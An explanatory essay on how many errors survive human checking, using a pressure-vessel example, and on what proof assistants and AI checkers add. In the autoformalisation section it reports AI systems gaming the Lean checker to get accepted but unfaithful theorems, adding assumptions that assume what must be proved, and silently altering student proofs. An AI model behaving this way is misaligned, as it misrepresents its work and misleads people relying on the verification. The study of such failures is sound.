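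Engineers who estimate very small risks are more like the dealers, because the designer of a vessel will probably never see it fail, even if the true risk is a thousand times the estimate.

Another reason for overconfidence is that people are unaware of most of their errors. Allwood's studies of people solving statistical problems found that many undetected errors had raised no suspicion, and that people who did become suspicious often failed to find the problem. They caught many errors only because they paused to check recent work for no particular reason. Panko mentions a driving study in which people pressed the wrong pedal about once an hour, although its director had worried that this error would be too rare to measure.

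Catching errors can make people more confident. In a ship simulator, skilled officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels, and each collision they avoided made them more confident in their skill. An engineer who finds six errors in a calculation may also feel reassured, although finding that many is a reason to suspect that more remain.

Training can reduce overconfidence. In one experiment, people stopped being overconfident after they got feedback on five deceptively difficult problems. Panko tried the simpler approach of warning students how many others had made errors on the same task, and describes the results as modest.

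An author's confidence is still some evidence that a claim is true, especially if the author has a record of being right about similar things. Without such a record, readers should give "I am certain" much less weight than it seems to deserve, and the difference between "99% sure" and "99.9999% sure" may mean almost nothing.

### The million-statements test

In *Infinite Certainty*, the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) uses calibration to test claims of extreme confidence. Being 99.9999% sure of something implies that one could make a million statements, each equally open to doubt, and get about one wrong. Making that many statements would take about a year at a rate of one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day.

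The statements have to be independent, with separate reasoning behind each one. Yudkowsky thinks people might reach 99.99% confidence in "2 + 2 = 4", which corresponds to one error in 10,000 statements. He doubts they can reach it for "53 is a prime number".

Peter de Blanc (2008) gives an example that supports this in a blog post also called *Infinite Certainty*. In an online chat, he asked someone who had given a probability of 1 that 7 is prime to promise him $100 if it ever turned out not to be. The person agreed, and de Blanc offered the same bet on other numbers. The person correctly refused 27, 33, 39 and 49, but the last of the 13 numbers they accepted was 51, which is 3 × 17.

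The person had been awake for about 24 hours. Critics of the test say the story shows someone becoming careless and gives no reason to doubt that 7 is prime. They also point out that a person can be justifiably sure of one statement without being able to think of 9,999 others that are just as certain. Both points seem right. The relevant measure is how often statements with equally good support are false, not a person's stamina in producing them.

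It also seems possible to be 99.99% sure that 53 is prime. A number that is not prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. The square root of 53 is less than 8, so it is enough to try 2, 3, 5 and 7, which leave remainders of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If each division has a 1% chance of error, there is about a 4% chance that at least one is wrong. If someone does the whole check three times and errors are independent, the chance of an error in all three is 0.04³, or about one in 16,000. Repeating the check does not protect against misunderstanding what a prime is, but many other people have used the same definition and got the same answer.

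### Lottery odds and long arguments

A reader commenting on *Advancing Certainty* (2010), an essay by the blogger Komponisto, used lotteries to make a stronger objection to the test. If nobody could be more than 99.9999% sure of losing, everybody would have to allow at least a one in a million chance of winning. A ticket would then be a bargain whenever the jackpot was more than a million times its price. But people can know that lottery tickets are usually a bad buy.

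In a lottery with 100 million equally likely combinations, a million people with one ticket each could all say "I will not win", and on average only 0.01 of them would be wrong. Another commenter replied that this doesn't pass the test, because all million statements depend on the same reasoning. That is true, but it shows a limitation of the test, since the lottery odds are correct even if there are not a million unrelated subjects on which anyone can be this sure.

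In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a conflict in his own views about whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the world. He did not think he could make a million statements as well supported as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. But he would have been much more alarmed by a device with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world. He left the conflict unresolved and advised people not to turn a vague feeling of doubt into a number. Part of the explanation may be that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

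Komponisto thinks people have become too afraid of overconfidence. On this view, a probability measures the strength of the evidence, and doubt needs reasons just as belief does. Scientists have made mistakes before, but once they understand a mistake they can avoid repeating it, so their past record is no longer a fair guide. To exclude the effects of fatigue, Komponisto suggests imagining a computer that applies one's model of the world to thousands of cases.

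This is a good argument against adding the same amount of doubt to every claim. However, the computer would remove only slips. If the model leaves something out, the computer will repeat the error in every case where the omission matters. A measured rate of error in similar work is also a reason for doubt, even when nobody can identify the wrong step. Learning from past mistakes should lower that rate, but the size of the reduction needs to be measured.

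Lottery odds are more trustworthy than the result of a long calculation for several reasons. The calculation is short, and the organisers design the draw to match the calculation's assumptions. Regular draws with millions of tickets would soon show if the odds were badly wrong. A mistake would also have to be very large to matter to a buyer, since even a one in ten million chance of winning is tiny.

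The engineer's pressure vessel calculation has none of these advantages. It has 100 steps, its assumptions about loads and materials may not hold, and a thousandfold error could go unnoticed for decades. To pass a version of Yudkowsky's test, the engineer would need to make ten million such calculations, each for a different vessel with its own assumptions, and see only about one vessel fail within a year. The one-in-ten-million figure would be much more believable if it came from hundreds of millions of years of combined service by nearly identical vessels, because it would then be based on observed failures, just as confidence in lottery odds is based partly on observed draws.

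## Estimating how many errors human checking removes

A person who checks someone else's work usually finds between a quarter and two-thirds of the errors. The share is higher for typing errors and close to zero for things the author left out. Further checks help, but each one tends to find less than the one before, because errors that one person misses are often hard for others to see too.

### What one checker finds

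Most measurements of how well people check use planted errors, which researchers call seeded errors. The table gives results from Panko's 2008 and 2016 reviews.

| What people checked | Share of errors one person found |
|---|---|
| Spelling errors that do not form a word ("ther" for "there") | 85% to 95% |
| Spelling errors that form another word ("love" for "live") | about 70% |
| Computer code (2008 review) | 40% to 60% |
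| Computer code (2016 review) | 20% to 40% |
| Spreadsheets (nine experiments, over 1,000 people) | 60% on average |

In the studies behind the 2008 figures, people looked at every word, line or formula, so a quick skim would probably find fewer errors. In one of the spreadsheet experiments, experienced users finished sooner than other people but found no more errors.

The two ranges for code meet only at 40%. The reviews cite different sources, and the lower range comes from seven publications from 1978 to 1997. The choice of errors could easily account for the difference. In a 2004 study that Panko describes, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% found each of the three hardest errors, fewer than 40% found each of the seven hardest, and fewer than 60% found even the simplest ones. The average detection rate was therefore below 44%, well below the usual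 60% for spreadsheets. Inspectors also find fewer errors if they rush or go on for too long. A reasonable range for the share of errors found by someone checking code or a calculation alone seems to be 20% to 60%.

Journal reviewers do no better. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two. In a larger experiment at the same journal, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers papers with nine major errors each. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, or 29%, and training had little effect. Most of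 the added errors were flaws in method, which are harder to find than slips. The figures may also be a little low, since a reviewer who has found good reasons to reject a paper may not list every other flaw.

Swain and Guttmann assumed much better checking in nuclear plants. They estimated that a checker with a written procedure misses 10% of errors, a checker without one misses 20%, and someone who takes separate measurements misses only 1%. These estimates rest on experience in weapons production and on studies of factory inspectors, not on data from nuclear plants. They also apply only when the checker can see that something is wrong, such as a valve that is closed when it should be open, so they don't cover checking a calculation, where the checker has to work out the right answer first.

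The factory inspectors found between 30% and 90% of defects. They did worst when no more than 1% of items were defective, when they only had to look, and when they had to watch for several kinds of defect at once. All three conditions could apply to a colleague who reads through the pressure vessel calculation.

Finding an error does not always remove it, because the author may dispute it. Panko uses the term "Cassandra errors" for errors that are hard to prove even after someone has noticed them. Detection rates from experiments therefore overstate how many errors checking removes, particularly for errors of judgement.

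### Why further checks find less

If each check finds a share d of the errors, and the checks are independent, n checks leave a share

(1 − d)^n.

If each check removes 60% of the remaining errors (d = 60%), one check leaves 40% of the original errors, two leave 16% and three leave 6.4%. By the same calculation, twenty checks would leave about one error in 91 million, which is not credible.

One reason is that checkers find the easy errors first. In the version of the pressure vessel calculation that sorts the steps by type, the engineer makes an average of 0.56 errors in copying and arithmetic and 0.6 in formulas. Suppose the engineer also makes an average of 0.2 important omissions (another invented figure). Suppose too that each checker finds 90% of the copying and arithmetic errors, half of the wrong formulas and none of the omissions, in line with Panko's rough detection rates.

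| Average number of errors | Before checking | After one check | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and arithmetic | 0.56 | 0.056 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Formulas | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Omissions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.36 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Three equally good checkers work alone, one after another. The first finds 59% of the errors, the second finds 36% of those that remain, and the third finds 23% of those still left. Omissions make up 15% of the errors at the start but more than 70% of those left after three checks.

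An experiment at an electronics plant had broadly similar results. According to Swain and Guttmann, experienced inspectors found 45% of the defects in the first inspection and about 15% more in each of the next two. That left about 25% of the defects after three inspections, whereas three independent inspections would have left 17%. The inspectors found far fewer defects in later inspections, and essentially no new ones after the sixth. They knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks to be less effective in ordinary work.

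Checkers also share sources of error. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, point out that two people may rely on the same procedure, instrument or understanding of the situation. If one person fails, that is evidence that the shared source is faulty, which makes the other more likely to fail. A failure can also make the next task harder by adding stress or using up time.

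Swain and Guttmann give the example of a technician who calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment and has a 1% chance of setting that equipment up incorrectly. They judged that a technician who found that two instruments in a row needed adjusting would suspect the equipment 90% of the time, which leaves a one in 1,000 chance that all three end up wrong. If the technician instead had a separate 1% chance of getting each instrument wrong, the chance of getting all three wrong would be one in a million. Three colleagues who check a calculation against the same faulty table of steel strengths also share a source of error, but nothing may prompt them to suspect the table.

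Finally, people rely on each other. A checker who trusts the author expects the work to be right and can overlook an obvious error. At one assembly plant that Swain and Guttmann describe, an inspector was supposed to look up the required tightness of a bolt and watch the meter as an assembler tightened it. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler for the value. The assembler then watched the inspector instead of the meter and stopped when the inspector said "OK". An analyst who assumed this check caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the chance of a wrongly tightened bolt by a factor of ten.

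Authors may become more careless when they know that someone will check their work, but the effect would have to be large to make checking useless. If a colleague finds 60% of the errors, the author would have to make two and a half times as many to cancel out the benefit. Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case in the kind of work they studied.

### Equations for dependence

THERP, Swain and Guttmann's method, has five levels of dependence between two tasks. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that a single equation covers them all. If k is the ordinary chance that the second person fails, the chance that they fail after the first person has failed is

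a + (1 − a) × k,

where a is the degree of dependence. When a is 0 the tasks are independent, and when a is 1 the second failure is certain.

| Level | Value of a | Second failure if k is 1% | Second failure if k is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1% | 40% |
| Low | 1/20 | 6% | 43% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 15% | 49% |
| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 70% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Dependence between checkers matters most when they are otherwise reliable. If a second checker would miss 1% of errors when working independently, even low dependence makes them six times as likely to miss an error that the first checker missed. It makes little difference for a checker who would miss 40% anyway. For routine checks in a plant, Swain and Guttmann assumed high dependence between successive checkers and counted no benefit from more than two. If the first checker misses 10% of errors and the second misses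 half of those, 5% remain, compared with 1% if the second independently missed 10%.

Swain and Guttmann explained their choice of values for a, but they relied on plausibility rather than data. Yang and Park's statement that the values have no documented technical basis is therefore slightly unfair. Swain and Guttmann rejected a logarithmic scale because it gave unbelievably low chances of two failures in a row. They also tried spacing the levels evenly, but for two tasks with a 1% chance of failure each, moving from zero to low dependence then raised the chance of a double failure from 0.01% to 0.25%, which they thought was too big a jump. They settled on roughly 5%, 15% and 50% as "interim values", which analysts have now used for more than 40 years.

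Yang and Park estimated a from records of student operators who ran a reactor start-up on a simplified simulator. For the eight pairs of actions in their results, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. However, each pair has only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. One of the 100% estimates comes from a single student who failed at both actions.

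The estimates are probably too high as well. Yang and Park assumed that, without dependence, students would fail at the second action only 0.1% of the time, but the students failed at the first action in 6% to 33% of trials, depending on the pair. If students normally fail at the second action 20% of the time, a 20% failure rate after an earlier failure shows no dependence, but the method would still estimate a at about 20%. All eight pairs also had at least one double failure, and a pair with none would have given an estimate of zero. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary, and it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a source of new values.

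Even a larger study might not produce one set of values that fits every task. In its newer guidance, the NRC has analysts first identify what could link two failures, then estimate a probability only if the link is neither absent nor complete. That seems a better approach for checking calculations too, since two checkers' errors might be almost independent in arithmetic but completely dependent where they share an assumption.

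### Minimum values for repeated failures

Multiplying several human error probabilities can easily give a figure that is too small to believe, even after allowing for dependence, so some analysts set a minimum. *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues, 2005) suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about one in 100,000 without a justification, because it is hard to rule out rare events, such as a heart attack, that could stop a whole series of actions.

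In *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) report that later guidance sometimes relaxes the minimum to one in a million, and that neither number has a particular technical basis. They also found that a minimum can distort the results. Suppose two accident sequences each involve three human failures, and an analyst raises the combined probability of each set to one in 100,000. The total is two in 100,000. But if the minimum represents the chance of a single heart attack that would cause both sets of failures, the analyst has counted that chance twice. Presley and colleagues recommend making a best estimate without a minimum, then applying a minimum to see whether it would change the decision.

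Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, keep the minimum but model it as a separate event that can defeat almost any of the operators' actions after an accident begins. This should avoid the double counting. They also suggest that the probability of a crew pursuing the wrong goal altogether is five in 100,000 if there is more than an hour to recover and five in 10,000 if there is less.

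These figures are for trained crews following rehearsed procedures, so they are far too low for an original calculation, but the idea behind them is still useful. A group of checkers can also pursue the wrong goal, for instance by confirming that a vessel will withstand steady pressure when the danger is repeated heating and cooling. Having more people do the same check does not reduce the chance of this.

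### Double checks in hospitals and software teams

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it. Zayed Alsulami, Sharon Conroy and Imti Choonara (2012) reviewed the evidence on this practice in *Double checking the administration of medicines* and found little of good quality. In one study, the error rate fell by about 30%, from about 3.0 to 2.1 per 1,000 doses, when a second nurse took part.

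The effect may be so small because of how nurses carry out the checks. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses to children in hospital. Only about 1% of the mandatory double checks were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, much like the assembler who told the inspector what to expect. These double checks did not significantly reduce errors compared with a check by one nurse.

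Code inspection teams usually have three to five people or more. Groups find 70% to 80% of errors according to Panko's 2008 review, and around 80% according to *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000). It is unclear whether the same people would find more or fewer errors working independently. Three independent inspectors who each found 40% to 60% of errors would together find 78% to 94%, so teams seem to do somewhat worse. But if each inspector found only 20% to 40%, three would together find 49% to 78%, and teams would do at least as well. In that case, discussion may make up for inspectors' tendency to miss the same errors.

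Even intensive checking leaves some errors. Panko reports that formal testing takes about a third of the effort in software development, and that errors remain in about 0.1% to 0.3% of lines of code after several stages of testing. Inspectors find errors in roughly 2% to 4% of lines, so testing probably removes between 85% and 97% of errors. Testing includes running the program, which can reveal errors that people miss when they read the code. There is usually no equivalent test for a safety argument about very rare failures.

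### Estimating the errors that both checkers missed

When two people check the same work separately, the overlap between the errors each one finds can give an estimate of how many they both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

Suppose that one checker finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 8 errors are on both lists. The first checker found 8 of the second checker's 10 errors, which suggests that the first checker finds 80% of all errors. If 12 errors are 80% of the total, the total is 15. In general, if the checkers find n₁ and n₂ errors and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

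n₁ × n₂ / m.

Together, the two checkers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 of the estimated 15 errors, so about one remains. The estimate is not very stable when the numbers are this small. If they had found 6 errors in common instead of 8, the estimated total would be 20, and 4 would remain.

Estimating the total number of errors from the overlap between two checkers' findings doesn't require anyone to invent realistic mistakes, as seeding errors does. But the method assumes that the checkers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. If some errors are invisible to both checkers, the estimate will be too low. For example, suppose a document has 100 errors, of which 20 are invisible, and each checker finds 75% of the other 80. Each finds 60, and on average they have 45 in common. The estimated total is 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. Together they have found 75 different errors, so it looks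 as if 5 remain, when there are really 25.

Checkers who talk to each other will also find more of the same errors, which lowers the estimate further. If two checkers look for different kinds of error, their findings will overlap little and the estimate may be too high. When two people have done the same kind of check, a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is weak evidence that the work is nearly free of errors.

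### The pressure vessel calculation after three checks

In the main version of the example, the engineer makes one error on average and has a 63% chance of making at least one. Suppose three colleagues check the work and each finds 60% of the errors. If they find errors independently, all three miss 6.4% of them, leaving an average of 0.064 errors. The chance that at least one error remains is then about 6%.

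Now suppose that a fifth of the errors are invisible to all the checkers, and that each checker finds 75% of the rest. A single checker still finds 0.8 × 75%, or 60%, so an experiment with one checker could not tell the two cases apart. After three checks, the share of errors that remain is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 0.2125,

and the chance of at least one remaining error is 19%.

| Number of checks | Chance of a remaining error, independent checks | Chance of a remaining error, a fifth invisible |
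|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 15% | 22% |
| 3 | 6% | 19% |
| 5 | 1% | 18% |

If a fifth of the errors are invisible to checkers, even an unlimited number of checks would leave an 18% chance that an error remains. The true share is hard to measure because checking doesn't find these errors. A fifth does not seem extreme, since many errors in Panko's spreadsheet experiments were omissions, which people rarely detect.

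In this example, THERP's equations would understate the chance that an error remains after three checks. The second checker misses 62.5% of the errors that the first one missed, which puts *a* between its values for moderate and high dependence. The third checker misses 85% of the errors that both earlier checkers missed, because most of those errors are invisible. THERP considers only the influence of the immediately preceding task, so an analyst would use 62.5% again and get a 14% chance of a remaining error instead of 19%.

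Suppose one in four remaining errors is material, as in the earlier example. The chance of at least one material error after three checks is then about 1.6% if the checks are independent and 5% if a fifth of the errors are invisible. The 5% could be too low, because invisible errors such as a missing load or a wrong model seem more likely to be material than a slip in one number.

### Making checks less dependent

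Checkers can reduce dependence by doing the work differently from the author. Swain and Guttmann illustrate this with someone who fills in a tax return. If the person adds a column of numbers twice from top to bottom, the second pass is likely to repeat an error in the first. Adding from bottom to top is better, though a badly written 3 could still look like an 8 both times. If the person waits a day and starts again without looking at the earlier work, the arithmetic is essentially independent. But a person who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably misunderstand it again, so catching errors of interpretation requires a different person or source.

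The colleague checking the pressure vessel should therefore work from the original requirements, not the engineer's summary. Ideally, the colleague would also list the loads and the ways the vessel could fail before seeing the calculation, since people are bad at noticing what is missing from a page. Code inspections usually begin with a meeting in which the author explains the requirements. Panko considers it critical that inspectors understand these, because otherwise they cannot spot omissions. But the author may also pass on a misunderstanding, so the inspectors should read the requirements themselves too.

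Panko recommends typing input data twice and comparing the two versions, because the same random typing error is unlikely to occur twice in the same place. This does not catch errors in the source. Panko is much more sceptical of looking over the results to see whether they are reasonable. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but people are not very good at it, and those who find nothing wrong may conclude there are no errors. It is also a mistake to check only the difficult parts. Long formulas are more likely to be wrong than short ones, but there are usually many more short ones, so Panko thinks most errors are probably in the easy parts.

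Thornsbury and colleagues list a change of crew, different goals and an intervening success as factors that make two control-room failures more independent. Presley and colleagues add independent sources of information and plenty of time. Most of these have counterparts in the review of a calculation. A reviewer from another organisation may not share the engineer's habits, and one asked to find a way for the vessel to fail has a different goal from one asked to approve the design. Software that checks each step can also help with some kinds of error, but it will not detect that the engineer has left out a load.

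Adding a different kind of check can remove more errors than repeating the same one many times. In the pressure vessel example with invisible errors, more colleagues like the first three could only reduce the chance of a remaining error from 19% to 18%, but a separate analysis that found half of the invisible errors would reduce it to 11%.

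## Judging what proof assistants and AI checkers add

A colleague checking a calculation may miss a wrong step that looks right. A proof assistant checks every step against fixed rules, so it can remove nearly all deductive errors from a piece of mathematics. It cannot check whether the mathematics describes the right problem. AI models can look for any kind of error, including in ordinary text, but they miss errors and raise false alarms.

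### How a proof assistant works

Someone writes the theorem in a formal language, where every term has an exact definition. They then supply a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

A number is even if it equals r + r for some whole number r. To prove, for example, that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as r + r and s + s and show that their sum is double r + s. The kernel checks that (r + r) + (s + s) equals (r + s) + (r + s), using rules of addition that it has already checked. It would reject the proof if we used r + 1 instead of r + s.

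Proof assistants also include large, complicated programs that help people find proofs. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, nobody needs to trust these programs, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce. The same is true of AI models that write proofs.

The intermediate steps don't even need to mean anything. In November 2026, L. Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers, as 175,187 machine-written files for the proof assistant Lean. A critic objected that the proof relied on a geometric condition defined as "true", which anything would satisfy. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, confirmed this but pointed out that it does not invalidate the proof, because a step that adds nothing is harmless if the other steps still lead to the theorem. The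 final statement is what matters, and Schiller found that it was the standard one from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms.

### When the formal statement is wrong

In an invented example, an engineer wants to prove that one wall can be thick enough for every pressure a vessel will reach. A simple formula gives the stress in the wall as P × r / t, where P is the pressure, r the radius and t the thickness. The stress must stay below a limit L. The intended theorem is:

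There is a thickness t such that, for every pressure P above zero that the vessel can reach, P × r / t < L.

The formal version has the two parts in a different order:

For every pressure P above zero that the vessel can reach, there is a thickness t such that P × r / t < L.

The formal version is weaker because it allows a different thickness for each pressure, while a real vessel has only one wall. It is also easy to prove, since t = 2Pr / L always gives a stress of L / 2. The formal version would be true even if the pressure had no upper limit, in which case no wall would be thick enough. Lean would accept the proof, and a busy reader might not notice the change of order.

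Contradictory assumptions are another danger. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about a number that is both below and above zero. No such number exists, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion.

A faithful theorem can still rest on assumptions that don't hold in the real world. The formula in the example is accurate only for thin walls, and the limit L depends on the steel. Lean can check what follows from the formula and the limit, but it has no information about the actual vessel.

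### How often AI systems formalise statements unfaithfully

Three audits from 2026 compared machine-made formal statements with their sources: *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues), *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues) and *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues).

| Audit | What the AI system formalised | Unfaithful statements |
|---|---|---|
| Meek and colleagues | A numerical analysis textbook | 42% |
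| Meek and colleagues | Hundreds of pages of analysis | 25% |
| Meek and colleagues | A combinatorics textbook | 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Textbook statements, using GPT-5.2 with tools | at least 27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same statements, using GPT-6 Astra | at least 0.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same statements, using Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.4% |
| Bai and colleagues | 20 research papers on optimisation | 5% |

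These rates are all shares of statements that Lean had accepted as well formed. The numerical analysis project had the highest rate, even though its finished proofs had no gaps and no extra axioms. In one case, the textbook's theorem covered matrices of any size, but the AI system proved it only for sizes 1 to 7. Other formal versions left out part of the statement or added an assumption.

The 42% is probably somewhat too high. Another AI model made the judgements. Two of the researchers re-graded 20 of them and agreed with all ten "faithful" verdicts but only eight of the ten "unfaithful" ones. If that pattern holds for the rest, the true share is about 34%. The 25% is weaker evidence, because the judge mostly compared the formal statements with descriptions that the same AI system had written.

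The low rates for the two newest models are minimums, since nobody reviewed the translations that the automatic judge accepted. The models also translated single statements from public textbooks, which they may have seen in training. Bai and colleagues set a harder task, in which the software had to translate whole papers and prove every result. Their 5% is a better guide for research, though it comes from one branch of mathematics. (Their text gives 21 unfaithful statements out of 494, but their figures for individual papers add up to 24 out of 497.)

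Unfaithful statements clustered within papers. Thirteen of the 20 papers had none, whereas independent errors at the same average rate would have left only six or seven with none. Finding one unfaithful statement in a formalisation is therefore a reason to trust the others less.

Pressure to pass the checker seems to be one cause of these errors. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages and try again, the share of statements that Lean accepted rose by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from statements that failed the faithfulness test. Bai and colleagues' software could add an assumption to a theorem after repeatedly failing to prove it. Sometimes this restored a condition that the paper had left implicit, but in one case it assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to establish.

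Formalisation can also hide errors in the original. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). Often the student had made a small error that stopped Lean from processing the step, and the system had corrected it without being instructed to. A successful formalisation may therefore show that a corrected version of an argument is valid while people are still using the original.

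AI models can help to check faithfulness, but they aren't yet reliable enough to do it alone. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 197 cases from real projects, and the best, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 83% correctly. Qiu and colleagues also mention an OpenAI manuscript whose theorem requires a two-dimensional object, a condition that the formal version omits. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation, but people who don't read the documentation may not notice it.

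### Bugs in kernels and verified software

A soundness bug is a fault in the kernel that lets it accept a proof of something false. One such proof is enough to prove any statement. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, which Lean accepted because of a soundness bug. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as quoted on Tildes, Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the bug.

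Checking the proof with a second, separately written checker is a good defence, but both checkers can accept the same false proof. The checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed how one proof could exploit the bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described three more ways to prove a falsehood, all found by a researcher using OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of them.

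Some bugs are outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that appeared to pass because of a fault in how Lean cuts up text strings. Proofs with very large computations sometimes use compiled programs that the kernel doesn't check. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports that a program left over from an earlier version of a test made Lean accept a proof of a false statement. The researchers also produced a version of their main proof that relies on the kernel alone.

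The three bugs that OpenAI's models found can be triggered only by deliberately constructed input, so someone writing a proof in good faith is very unlikely to trigger them by accident. The risk may be higher with an AI system that makes thousands of attempts and keeps whatever Lean accepts. Even so, the chance of a kernel failure seems tiny compared with a 5% chance that a formal statement doesn't match the intended claim. A random hardware fault is even less of a concern, because it would have to turn a rejection into an acceptance, and anyone can rerun the check on another computer.

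Programmers use similar methods to prove that software meets a specification, which is a formal description of what it should do. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems. The proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code. More recently, the software firm TBTL found a bug in cvc5, a program that many verification tools use to settle individual steps of a proof. In *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, TBTL warns that the bug could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic software. Errors in specifications may be more common than either false assumptions or bugs in verification tools. In a discussion of the blog post *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer recalls that the problems in their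 own verified code were usually subtle specification errors.

### How many errors AI models find in papers

Researchers test AI checkers much as they test human ones, by planting errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models insert errors into papers from a machine learning conference. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims, and the process produced 713 paper-error pairs. Five models then listed the passages they judged most likely to contain the error. The best, GPT 5, included the right passage in its top ten for 39% of the pairs and in its top three for 19%. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included it in its top ten for 20%.

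These scores do not penalise false alarms. If GPT 5 lists ten passages for every paper, only about one passage in 25 contains the planted error. Some of the others may contain real errors by the original researchers, but a reader would have to check them all to find out.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and asked two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, to review them. With an ordinary request for a review, they found 12% of the errors. Also telling them to compare the paper's numbers, tables and figures raised this to 22%. Pixtral-Large found about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, but with the ordinary request neither model found any cases where the text reversed the direction of a trend. Including the figures made detection worse, and half of the reviews written without the figures described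 figures anyway.

Medical reviewers in the earlier experiment at the *British Medical Journal* found 29% of planted errors, but the papers and errors were too different for a fair comparison. The models in both AI studies are also old by late 2026. In a newer study of a narrower task, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol look for unfaithful translations with Lean's help. The models caught 47 of the 57 translations (82%) that a majority of human reviewers had judged unfaithful. They also flagged 4 of the 12 that the majority had judged faithful, and Lean confirmed that two of those four were wrong. Comparing two short statements is much easier than finding a flaw in a whole paper, so 82% would be too high an estimate for whole papers.

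False alarms from AI checkers can be extremely common. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three freely downloadable models on thousands of articles from eight journals. Thelwall instructed them to report only "clear errors" in the research methods and to leave out anything they were unsure about. They reported clear errors in 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the journal and the model. The rate varied more between models than between journals. In an informal check of 30 articles, Thelwall found only two with plausible claims of error, and those were too complex to be sure about. The other claims were wrong or concerned minor points, such as a missing decimal point.

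### Why rare errors make alarms less reliable

Suppose a checker flags 90% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones. In a calculation with 1,000 steps, the number of false alarms depends on how many steps are correct:

| Share of steps that are wrong | Wrong steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 99.8 | 2% |

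In general, if e is the share of steps that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the share of correct steps that the checker flags, the share of flags that are right is

e × d / (e × d + (1 − e) × f).

Zhang and colleagues use this formula to explain why a smaller share of GPT-5.2's rejections were correct when it judged translations by newer models. Most of its rejections were correct for older models, but for the two newest, their review classified only 4 of 54 as real translation errors. The newest models' translations contained fewer errors to find, so GPT-5.2 had not necessarily become a worse judge.

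A checker with many false alarms can still be useful. The engineer's calculation has 100 steps and one error on average, so this checker would flag about 11 steps, and the other 89 would contain only 0.1 errors on average. A person can examine 11 steps much more closely than 100. But people who see ten false alarms for every real error may begin to dismiss every alarm.

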